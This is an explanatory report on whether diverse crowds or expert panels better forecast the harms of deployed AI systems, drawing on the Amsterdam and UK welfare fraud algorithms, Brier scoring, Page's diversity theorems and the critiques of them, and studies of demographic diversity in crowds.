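# Forecasting harms from deployed AI systems: diverse crowds compared with expert panels

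## What is being forecast, and who is asked

Forecasting the harms of an AI system means predicting what damage it will do in use, how likely that damage is and how bad it would be. Developers do this before a launch, and public bodies do it before they let software make decisions about residents. Most of them ask experts. Research on group judgement suggests another option, which is to ask a large group of people from many backgrounds and combine their separate answers. It is unclear whether such a crowd foresees AI harms better than experts do. No one appears to have given both groups the same list of AI harms, waited for the outcomes and scored the answers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of judgement, such as economic forecasts and general-knowledge questions, and may not apply to AI harms.

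### Three jobs in one forecast

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would screen new welfare applications for serious errors, a task that caseworkers did by hand. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project's history. The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, and payments were sometimes delayed in the meantime.

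Forecasters of Smart Check's harms first had to list them, a step this report calls harm identification. They could start with precedents. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud with the help of a risk-profiling algorithm, and Gilman (2026), in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, discusses that scandal alongside similar ones in Michigan and Australia. A system's design can also reveal its harms. In Rotterdam, a fraud-scoring algorithm fell hardest on migrant mothers in deprived areas, and van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that a close look at the model's categories would have exposed this before the city used it. They wrote in hindsight, but the categories had been available to examine from the start.

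Amsterdam consulted several groups about the project. The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved it. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders, told the city to stop. Its members feared discrimination and said the tool was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

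Later events partly supported the council's view. In the first tests that spring, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training data and the gap nearly closed. The City of Amsterdam then listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach in its public register. But Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* documents that bias returned in the opposite direction when the model went live in the summer of 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22 percent more often than men. The city ended the pilot that November.

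So the council named the right kind of harm, but neither its objection nor the experts' approval included a probability, so we can't tell how well either group forecast. A committee that expects every such system to discriminate will be right whenever one does. To distinguish foresight from general suspicion, someone has to ask for the probability of a defined harm by a given date. For example, a forecaster could give a 30 percent chance that Smart Check will wrongly flag women at least 10 percent more often than men in its first three months, whereas "Smart Check may discriminate" is too vague to test.

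The Brier score is the usual way to score such answers. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Britain's welfare ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), used an automated tool to pick out suspicious housing benefit claims. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the tool did not use machine learning, but it did the same job as Smart Check. In the pilot, 64 percent of the flagged claims were wrong. Read as a forecast, that implies a 36 percent chance that a flagged household had done nothing wrong and would face a pointless review. In 2022–23, 63 percent of flagged households were in that position.

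The pilot's forecast of 0.36 scores (0.36 − 1)² = 0.41 for each blameless household and (0.36 − 0)² = 0.13 for each of the others, an average of 0.31 across all households. That is worse than the 0.25 that someone with no information would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Someone who had guessed the true rate would have scored 0.23.

### Why severity is different

The same tool also saved money. In 2021–22, each pound spent on full reviews saved £2.71, but over three years more than 200,000 people were investigated although they had done nothing to warrant it. A Brier score cannot settle whether the savings justified those investigations. People also disagreed about whether claimants were harmed. An inquiry by the UK's information commissioner, which sampled 11 local authorities, had reported no evidence that such algorithms harmed claimants. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000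 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures, describes innocent people put through intrusive reviews. The commissioner and Big Brother Watch may have looked at different evidence, but they also seem to disagree about whether a needless review is itself a harm.

Rating severity is partly a value judgement, even with a careful scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate 24 AI risks on a scale that covered ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. The researchers concede that these equivalences are hard to defend, and ask how many deaths would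 equal systematic voter suppression. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing showed that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

In Amsterdam, which group the model had treated unfairly depended on a value judgement about how to measure bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first version wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants, which looks like bias against the non-Dutch. But 39.6 percent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch, which looks like the opposite bias. Both calculations are correct. The city chose to equalise the first measure because it wanted the burden of groundless investigations to be spread evenly.

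Some aspects of severity can be checked, such as how many people lose payments, for how long, and how far into debt they fall. Judgments about how much these losses matter can't be scored for accuracy. On that question, people may deserve a hearing because they will bear the harm, regardless of how well they estimate probabilities.

### Experts, crowds and kinds of diversity

An expert panel is a group chosen for its knowledge of the subject. Saeri and colleagues admitted people with at least two years in a relevant role, or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, which is common in this field.

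The Delphi method collects a panel's judgement in several anonymous rounds. After each round, the organisers show every member how the others answered and why, and members may then revise their answers. Anonymity keeps senior members' reputations from swaying the rest, and the shared reasons let members clear up misunderstandings.

Knowing a subject and forecasting it well are separate skills. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel members were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate predictions, and that their probabilities may be less reliable as a result. Superforecasters are people whom researchers select for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, on questions that may have nothing to do with AI. Members of a lay crowd join regardless of their knowledge of AI or forecasting skill.

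None of these labels fits Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose members included people who lived on the benefits in question. Such experience is easy to confuse with diversity, which itself has several meanings. Demographic diversity is variety in traits such as gender, ethnicity, age, income or country. Occupational diversity is variety in work and training. Cognitive diversity is variety in the information people hold and the ways they reason, and it is the kind that theories of group accuracy rely on.

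One kind of diversity does not guarantee another. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues varied by occupation, with academics, officials, technologists and campaigners, but 68 percent of its members were men and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. A panel could balance every demographic trait and still consist of people who took the same degree, read the same reports and have never had a benefit payment stopped. Someone who has had a payment stopped may know things the others do not, such as what a delay does to a household in its second week, and that knowledge would add cognitive diversity too. The experience also gives that person a stake in the outcome, which may improve their judgement or bias it. Smart Check's project manager thought the council was biased in this way, with "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to approve.

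Organisers who want a cognitively diverse group do not always like the disagreement it produces. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an experiment by the decision researcher Jack Soll and two colleagues. Participants imagined that they owned a retail company and had been given four consultants to predict its value. The consultants came either from four different specialties or all from one. Participants who saw only the consultants' specialties preferred the mixed group, but those who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants who agreed with each other, and consultants in the mixed group agreed less often.

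### The wisdom of crowds

The case for asking a crowd usually starts with the statistician Francis Galton's analysis of a weight-guessing contest, published in *Nature* in 1907. Visitors to a livestock show in the west of England paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton analyzed 787 usable entries. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrects some errors in the published figures using the working papers. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the average was 1,197 pounds, the same as the ox's dressed weight.

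Galton read the result from the most famous crowd in the literature as a credit to democratic judgement. Within weeks, Perry-Coste (1907), a reader of *Nature*, disagreed in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*. He argued that most people who entered such contests were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged cattle for a living, so Galton had mistaken the judgement of experts for that of the general public. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some guesses were wildly off. But he admitted that he had no facts to test the point, so the crowd may have been mostly experts, and he proposed that future entry cards include a line for "Occupation".

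The journalist James Surowiecki opened the book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with this contest and set out four conditions under which a crowd tends to judge well. Diversity means each person brings some private information, or at least their own reading of the facts. Independence means people do not take their answers from those around them. If they do, they share errors that averaging cannot remove. Decentralisation means people draw on their own local knowledge, without a central authority telling them what to consider. Aggregation means some procedure turns the separate answers into one. The ox contest met all four conditions reasonably well, since each entrant filled in a card and Galton combined the estimates.

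One success at a livestock show is weak evidence of how often crowds succeed. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,000 questions in 50 topics, from the populations of countries to upcoming film awards and political events. About 1,700 online workers in the United States gave more than 500,000 responses. The researchers took the median of the numerical answers, or the most popular option for multiple-choice questions, and ranked this crowd answer against the individual answers.

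On a typical question the crowd had a modest lead, beating about 65% of individuals. Over a whole topic of 20 questions it beat about 85%, because individuals who did well on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd was seldom far off.

The crowd's lead shrank on topics where some participants were consistently skilled. It could not beat the participants who were consistently good at estimating national populations, but it outperformed nearly everybody on shop prices, where hardly anyone was consistently good. AI harms could resemble either topic, and whether a crowd would outperform the best individual forecasters depends largely on which. The experiment also supports the concern about independence. The crowd did worse when participants saw the running consensus before they answered, because poor early answers influenced later ones.

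### Three comparisons that people run together

Simoiu and colleagues compared a crowd with its own members, so their result doesn't show how crowds compare with experts or whether a more varied crowd would have done better. Those are two separate questions, and a third matters to any organisation that already has experts.

| Comparison | What differs between the groups | What a win for the first group would show |
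| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed crowd against uniform crowd | Variety of background, if knowledge and size are equal | Variety itself improves the forecast |
| Mixed crowd against expert panel | Variety, knowledge and usually size, all at once | The crowd is the better source, for whatever reason |
| Panel with a crowd added against the panel alone | The crowd's contribution | The crowd supplies something the panel lacks |

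A crowd may forecast less accurately than an expert panel and still improve the panel's forecasts, if it makes different mistakes or if one of its members names a harm that no expert had listed. A diverse crowd may also be more accurate than a uniform one while both are less accurate than the experts.

Amsterdam comes closest to the last row of the table. The city added the Participation Council to its professional reviewers, and the council's advice led the developers to use fewer variables and drop age from the model. The city then overrode the council on whether to run the pilot. Nobody can measure how useful that advice was, because no comparable city built Smart Check without such a council.

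Similar forecasts in Britain have yet to be checked. The DWP is testing an AI model that helps to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports warnings from researchers that some claimants could lose out. Checking those warnings will require outcome data for each group of claimants, which may be hard to get. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked the department for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, meaning traits such as sex and race. The department gave no rates in its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), but said that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

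## The mathematics of diverse crowds

The theoretical case for diverse crowds rests largely on two results by the social scientist Scott Page. The diversity prediction theorem relates the error of a crowd's average estimate to how much its members disagree. The "diversity trumps ability" theorem, which Page proved with the finance professor Lu Hong, is about people who take turns improving a solution. Writers often cite the two together, but they describe different tasks. The first resembles estimating the probability of a harm, and the second is closer to listing possible harms.

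### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose that several people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Person i answers sᵢ, and the crowd's answer, c, is the mean of all the answers. Each person's error splits into two parts:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

The term (sᵢ − c) is the person's distance from the crowd, and (c − θ) is the crowd's distance from the truth, which is the same for everyone. Now square both sides and average over all the people. The cross term disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is the theorem:

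(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, which Page calls their diversity. Romaniega points out in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023, revised 2025) that this is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Since variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members.

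In an invented example, 30 of every 100 claims that a new screening tool flags will turn out to be legitimate. Five experts and five laypeople forecast that number before the launch.

| Group | Estimates | Mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 10, 12, 15, 15, 18 | 14 | 263.6 | 7.6 | 256 |
| Lay crowd | 5, 20, 35, 50, 60 | 34 | 410 | 394 | 16 |
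| Lay crowd, each estimate 40 higher | 45, 60, 75, 90, 100 | 74 | 2,330 | 394 | 1,936 |

The typical expert is closer to the truth than the typical layperson, but the laypeople's mean is far more accurate than the experts' mean. The experts all guessed too low, so averaging doesn't cancel their errors. Two of the laypeople guessed too low and three too high, so most of their errors cancel. This pattern, in which estimates fall on both sides of the true value, is called bracketing.

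Its effect is easiest to see in absolute errors. The experts miss by 16 points on average, and their mean also misses by 16, so averaging doesn't help them. The laypeople miss by 18 points on average, but their mean misses by only 4. In the bottom row, where perhaps a scandal in the news has alarmed everyone, the average miss and the miss of the mean are both 44. Squared error obscures this slightly because it gives large misses so much weight that averaging reduces it even when everyone errs in the same direction. This is why the theorem still subtracts 394 in that row.

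### Why the identity cannot recommend anyone

The two lay crowds have the same diversity, but one has 121 times the squared error of the other, so an organiser cannot judge a crowd's accuracy from its diversity alone. Adding variance does not necessarily reduce error either, because both terms in the equation come from the same estimates and a new member changes both. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whom Romaniega quotes, has written that one more unit of diversity cuts the crowd's error as much as one more unit of ability. That would be right if an organiser could raise one term and hold the other constant.

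Suppose the expert panel in the table adds a sixth member. Someone who answers 90 is wrong by 60 points, but moves the panel's mean from 14 to 26.7 and cuts its squared error from 256 to 11. Someone who answers 0 is wrong by only 30 points, but raises the squared error to 336. Either person would make the panel more diverse, and the identity holds in both cases, but only the first errs in the opposite direction from the panel. Nobody can be sure which person that is until the outcome is known.

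The equation allows a large collective error even when diversity is large, provided that the average individual error is much larger. Page has sometimes claimed more than this. In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, he said that a large collective error requires small diversity, and blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong. He was more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he warned against choosing the most diverse group available, because estimates that are very far apart must include some bad ones.

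Economists' forecasts don't support the recipe either. Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, examined 3,053 surveys in which economists forecast American output, unemployment, inflation and housing construction. The surveys formed six data sets, drawn from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the Wall Street Journal. In all six, the squared error of the economists' mean forecast tended to be larger when they disagreed more, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.80.

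Disagreement probably did not cause those errors. In five of the six data sets, the economists also disagreed more when the figure they were forecasting was unusually high or low, and such figures are hard to predict. Only economists were surveyed, so the data cannot show what an outsider would have added. The data do suggest that a panel's average is less trustworthy when its members disagree widely.

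Nash also found that the economists shared a bias. In every data set, they tended to underestimate unusually high figures and overestimate unusually low ones, as if they relied too much on their experience of normal times. Forecasters might likewise underestimate an AI harm much larger than its precedents, and adding panelists with the same experience would not correct the error.

### When a crowd is wise

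The identity describes one question after the answer is known, whereas someone choosing a crowd has to think about how it will do on questions still to come. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, therefore treat each person's answer as a random variable. It may be biased, and it may be correlated with other people's answers. They call a crowd wise if

E[(C − Y)²] ≤ E[(P − Y)²]

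where Y is the true value, C is the crowd's answer, P is the answer of one member picked at random, and E stands for the expected value. The crowd's answer can be any weighted average, as long as the weights are fixed in advance. The random pick can favour members with better records, which makes the test stricter than a comparison with the typical member.

Crowds pass this test under a wide range of conditions, even when their members are biased and have influenced one another. Averaging reduces the scatter in the answers, and that usually outweighs the bias. The main exception is when the group can identify its best member for certain. This may be possible for a puzzle whose answer is obvious once somebody says it, but not for estimating a probability.

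Davis-Stober and colleagues also worked out that the best person to add to a group is the one whose answers differ most from everyone else's, ideally someone who tends to guess high when the others guess low. They compare this to an investor buying an asset that does well when the rest of the portfolio does badly. A less skilled forecaster can therefore improve a group more than a more skilled one, and their framework quantifies this trade-off between skill and difference. However, an organiser needs to know how people's past errors correlate to use it, and forecasters of AI harms seldom have a long enough record to show that.

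A crowd is "wise" in this sense if its error is lower than its members' average error, even if its estimate is inaccurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the researchers had given participants information that made them more biased. The original study had concluded that the crowd did badly. In the reanalysis, the crowd was inaccurate but still did better than individuals under every condition. The frightened lay crowd in the table is also wise, since its squared error of 1,936 is lower than its members' average of 2,330. The expert panel's squared error is only 256, so a crowd can pass this test easily and still be a much worse source than the experts.

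### "Diversity trumps ability"

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, start with a hiring decision. An organisation with a hard problem tests 1,000 applicants, all of them reasonably capable, and can hire either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 picked at random. Hong and Page look for conditions under which the random 20 would do better.

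Their model has a set of possible solutions, such as engine designs, and a function that gives each one a value, such as its efficiency. Each problem solver has a way of representing the solutions, called a perspective, and a rule for choosing which alternatives to try next, called a heuristic. A solver keeps moving to better solutions until it gets stuck at a local optimum, where none of the alternatives it considers is an improvement. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the group stops only when all its members are stuck at the same solution.

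Romaniega gives a small example with four solutions, a to d, and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, Solver 1 reaches a value of 0.75 and the other two each reach 0.69. Solver 1 gets stuck at b. If Solver 2 takes over there, it moves to c, and Solver 1 can then go on to d, the best solution. Together they reach d from any starting point. Solver 3 has the same average as Solver 2 but adds nothing to Solver 1, because its only move is one that Solver 1 can already make. Hong and Page also conclude from their general model that how much a person adds depends on what the rest of the group can already do.

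Their theorem needs these assumptions:

- All solvers value the solutions in the same way, and none of them ever replaces a solution with a worse one.
- There is a single best solution, but no solver finds it from every starting point (difficulty).
- At every other solution, at least one kind of solver in the pool does not get stuck (diversity).
- One kind of solver has a higher average score than all the others (uniqueness).

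The theorem concerns two groups of the same size. One is drawn at random from the pool, and the other consists of the best performers from a separate, much larger random draw. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are sizes for the groups and the larger draw at which the random group outperforms the best performers.

The first half of the proof shows that a large enough random group finds the best solution. Let m be the chance of drawing the rarest kind of solver. At any solution short of the best, at least one kind of solver is not stuck, so a randomly drawn solver is stuck there with a probability of at most 1 − m. The chance that all N₁ members of a random group are stuck there is at most (1 − m) to the power N₁, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If m is 5 percent, a group of 100 has at most a 0.6 percent chance of being stuck at any given point. The second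 half shows that a group of the best performers does no better than the single best solver, which sometimes fails. As the larger draw grows, it eventually includes enough copies of that solver to fill the group, and the copies all get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which uses smaller groups and no copies. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver consisted of three different step lengths, each from 1 to 12. The solver (1, 4, 11), for instance, checks the solution one step ahead, then four, then eleven, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. There are 1,320 such solvers. Hong and Page ranked them by how well they did alone, and then compared a group of the best with a group drawn at random. These are the averages over 50 trials:

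| Set-up | Best solvers | Random solvers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of 10, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Groups of 20, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Groups of 10, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best solvers were more alike than randomly chosen ones. In the groups of 10 with steps up to 12, two of the best solvers differed in 71 percent of their step positions on average, compared with 91 percent for two random solvers. The performance gap between the best and random groups was smaller in groups of 20, because the best 20 solvers were more varied than the best 10.

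However, the random solvers were only slightly less able than the best ones. In one typical run, the best of all the solvers scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3. The gap between AI specialists and members of the public may be far wider, and the simulation does not show whether diversity would make up for a wider gap.

Hong and Page modelled what they called functional diversity, which is close to cognitive diversity, and did not directly model differences in gender, ethnicity or age. They thought it plausible that functional and demographic diversity go together, but warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust. Experiments are needed to test whether demographic diversity brings varied thinking.

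### The dispute over the theorem

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem was false as published, although Page has written that it is true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is true. In her counterexample, two middling solutions have the same value. One solver swaps the first for the second, another swaps them back, and no solver gets from either to the best solution. This satisfies the diversity assumption because some solver always moves, even though these moves never improve the solution. The theorem becomes correct if no two solutions can have the same value.

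Thompson considers the corrected theorem trivial, and explains why with a die whose faces stand for six solvers, with number 1 the best. A group chosen by 50 throws almost certainly contains all six. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best 50 results are kept, they will almost certainly all be number 1. The theorem compares the first group, which contains everybody, including the best solver, with the second, which amounts to the best solver alone. An employer can't hire 50 people from six applicants, and people don't behave like copies of an algorithm. Thompson writes that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten human painters would be unlikely to do.

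Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page. But the theorem cannot explain that result, because the simulation breaks the theorem's assumptions. If the second-highest point on the circle is more than 20 steps from the highest, every solver that reaches it gets stuck. Thompson then built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and these did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

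That test may be stronger evidence against Hong and Page's measure of diversity than against the idea that diversity helps. The measure counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different solvers, although they use the same three steps in a different order. A group can therefore score very high on it even when its members search in much the same places.

Page replied in a 2015 letter to the same journal, which Romaniega quotes. He argued that the counterexample violated a condition in his book, under which some solvers can always find a solution of higher value. Romaniega found that the book's wording is weaker, and that the counterexample does apply to it. Daniel Kuehn, another defender, proposed a rule for breaking ties, but such a rule only chooses between the two middling solutions, and still nobody reaches the best one. Page's stronger condition does repair the theorem, but it assumes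 that somebody can always improve on an imperfect answer. The conclusion that a large enough group will find the perfect answer follows almost directly from that assumption.

Romaniega spells out the theorem's assumptions more fully than Thompson does. He counts 11, several of which Page leaves out when he presents the result to general audiences. He also objects to the way Page illustrates the theorem. In slides from a talk, Page (2021) compared a group with scores from 132 to 140 with a mixed group, and stated that the diverse group almost always wins by a substantial margin. The theorem instead compares a top group made up of copies of one solver with a random group that has to be large. Romaniega calculates that with 12 kinds of solver, it would take about 17 draws on average to get both the best solver and one that makes up for its weaknesses.

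He overstates one point when he uses the example with solutions a to d to claim that a group without Solver 1 cannot outperform it. Solvers 2 and 3 together end at c if they start at a, b or c, and at d if they start at d, which gives them an average of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for Solver 1. So a team of weaker solvers can outperform the best individual without including that individual, at least on the theorem's measure of performance.

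Romaniega's other main argument is a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity". He compares a group of similar solvers who never make a solution worse with a more varied group in which one member makes one particular solution worse. Members can undo each other's changes, and the group stops when that happens. The similar group always reaches the best solution, while the varied group sometimes gets stuck in a disagreement. Romaniega offers this as evidence that the winner depends on the assumptions, and does not claim that it describes society. In this theorem, the result depends on whether a group can reliably reject a bad suggestion.

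Other researchers take a middle position. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* lists some conditions that favour random groups. The problem must be rugged, meaning that similar solutions can have very different values, and there must be many possible ways to search. On smoother problems the best strategies still resemble one another, but a varied group gains less from using different ones.

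The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson defends a modest reading of Hong and Page's model. Most people assume that the best team consists of the best individuals, as in a relay race. On his reading, the model shows at least one coherent way for this assumption to fail, so it can't be true by definition. The critics can accept this reading. Thompson denies that the paper shows anything about real people, and Romaniega, who thinks diversity matters, denies that the theorem shows it matters more than ability. In his 2021 slides, Page still presents the result as general, provided that all the solvers are smart and their heuristics differ.

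### From problem solving to democracy

Landemore uses the theorem to argue for democracy, and Romaniega reconstructs her argument from her books and articles. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the long run, or whose way of thinking it will need. The simplest way to cover the possibilities is to include everyone, so inclusive decisions should tend to be better. Landemore calls this claim "Numbers Trump Ability" and takes it to support reforms such as replacing elected representatives with randomly selected citizens.

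The argument depends on the theorem's assumptions, and some of them fit politics badly. Hong and Page assume that all solvers agree on what counts as a better solution, but citizens often disagree about that. Hong and Page also assume that solvers never make things worse. Landemore answers that discussion filters out bad contributions, so an uninformed participant takes up the group's time but does not spoil the result. Romaniega objects that she assumes this filtering when she needs to prove it. He adds that under the theorem's assumptions every discussion ends in unanimity, which Landemore herself says is rare.

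Berger, Singer and colleagues argue in *Diversität und Demokratie* that the best performers in the Hong-Page model are not experts in any ordinary sense, and they examine a related model whose best performers can more plausibly be called experts. If they are right, a win for the random group in the Hong-Page model is little evidence that citizens would outdo specialists.

Landemore kept using the theorem after Thompson's critique, including in work published in 2021. She maintains that a group's intelligence depends more on how varied its members are than on their average ability. She has also said the argument could serve as an ideal for judging existing democracies, even if it fails to describe how they work.

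Her premise about uncertainty does not depend on the theorem. A developer who can't tell what sort of harm a new system will cause has good reason to consult people with many kinds of knowledge, but that doesn't imply that everyone's probability should count equally.

### Which assumptions fit harm forecasting

Listing possible harms is the part of forecasting that looks most like Hong and Page's search. The difficulty condition is easy to accept, since no single expert is likely to name every harm. The rule that nobody makes things worse also nearly holds, because adding an item to a list does not delete the old ones. Suppose ten engineers have each named a dozen harms, most of them the same. An eleventh engineer might name another dozen and add nothing new, while a benefit claimant who names three might add one, which is the difference between Solver 3 and Solver 2. Somebody has to take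 the time to look into a poor suggestion, but it does less damage to a list than to an average.

The diversity assumption is harder to meet. It requires that, for every gap in the list, the pool includes someone who can fill it. A developer that recruits only from its own industry may fail to meet this condition without noticing, and there may be some harms that no one thinks of before they happen.

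The group must also recognise a real harm when someone names it, and the assumption of shared values matters most here. In Hong and Page's model, everyone accepts an improvement as soon as they see it. Amsterdam, however, ran its pilot despite the Participation Council's warning about discrimination.

*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare people who take turns building on each other's solutions with people who work alone and submit their best. Which method did better depended on their skill and the problem's complexity, so it is unclear whether contributors to a harm forecast should take turns. Unlike a list of possible harms, the solutions in this study could be scored.

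The search model does not work for probability estimates. A group cannot tell just by looking that a forecast of 20 percent is better than one of 30 percent, so it cannot keep only the good suggestions. If it averages the forecasts, the result includes every bad one. In *Making the Difference* (2007), Page similarly distinguishes the portfolio effect of spreading risk from gains in problem solving, which he attributes to tools that do more in combination than separately.

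*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when people estimated quantities, and ability mattered more when they solved hard technical problems. For creative problems, which listing harms may resemble more closely, it was often unclear which mattered more. These findings point almost the opposite way from the conclusion that diversity is for listing harms and expertise is for estimating them, so that conclusion is too simple.

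The diversity prediction theorem is therefore the relevant one for probabilities, but forecasts of a single event can never fall on both sides of the outcome, because the outcome counts as either 0 or 1 and every forecast lies between them. Suppose three people forecast a harm with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the harm occurs. Their Brier scores average 0.387. The crowd's mean forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36, which is better only by the variance of the forecasts, 0.027. The person who said 0.6 scores 0.16, much better than the crowd's score.

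Bracketing is possible again when one forecast covers many cases, such as the households that the British housing benefit tool flagged, 63 percent of which were blameless. If one forecaster had given each household a 50 percent chance of being blameless and a second had given 76 percent, each would have scored 0.25 on average. Their mean, 63 percent, would have scored 0.23, the best possible score when every household gets the same probability. If the second forecaster had said 24 percent instead, the mean would have been 37 percent and would have scored 0.30, worse than the first forecaster's 0.25.

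## Whether people of different backgrounds judge differently

Diversity in Page's equation means the spread of people's estimates, but an organiser who wants a diverse crowd usually recruits by gender, ethnicity, age or politics. Recruiting this way improves the average only if people from different backgrounds give different answers and their errors offset each other. Psychologists have tested this on everyday estimates, and background mattered less than most people expect. Other researchers have asked people of different backgrounds what they hope for and fear from AI, and found some differences, but did not check whose expectations were right.

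### Three conditions for a gain

De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, start from a practical problem. Somebody who wants several opinions can often reach only a handful of people, most of them similar to one another, and may wonder how much accuracy that costs. Using simulations and surveys, they show that a small mixed crowd can do better than a small uniform one only if three conditions hold:

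- Social identity predicts judgement, so that men and women, for example, give different estimates on average.
- The difference is at least moderate in size.
- The groups' average estimates bracket the truth, with one group tending to guess too low and the other too high.

In the earlier invented example, 30 of every 100 claims flagged by the screening tool turn out to be legitimate. Two groups of people forecast that number. Within each group, individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 20 points of the group's average. The table gives the typical miss of a crowd of eight, calculated as the square root of its expected squared error.

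| Average estimate in each group | Eight people from one group | Four people from each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 and 30 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 28 and 32 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 25 and 35 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| 20 and 40 | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| 40 and 60 | 12.2 or 30.8 | 21.2 |

When the groups differ by 4 points, a fifth of a standard deviation, mixing them reduces the typical miss by about 4 percent. Recruiting eight more people from the same group would help more, cutting the miss to 5.4 points. Mixing reduces the miss by 18 percent when the gap is 10 points, which psychologists conventionally call moderate, and by 42 percent when it is 20 points. In the last row the gap is also 20 points, but both groups guess too high. The mixed crowd then misses by about as much as the two uniform crowds do on average, and by far more than the better of them.

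### Everyday estimates

In seven surveys, de Oliveira and Nisbett found that real judgements rarely meet these conditions. The nine tasks included predicting the points in a football game between rivals, the votes for presidential candidates, other people's opinions on political statements and the ratings of two dozen books (University of Michigan, *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions*, 2018).

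The researchers then averaged the answers within crowds of eight people. In *The value of maintaining diversity when selecting experts*, Baars (2021) explains that a mixed crowd had four people from each of two categories, while a uniform crowd had eight from one. The researchers compared the two kinds of crowd separately for each trait, such as gender or race.

Mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a very small margin. Estimates varied more within groups than between them, so a crowd of eight women or eight conservatives had much of the disagreement of a mixed crowd. Nisbett cautioned that although the link between demographics and numerical judgement is often weak, some social factors may still predict some kinds of judgement.

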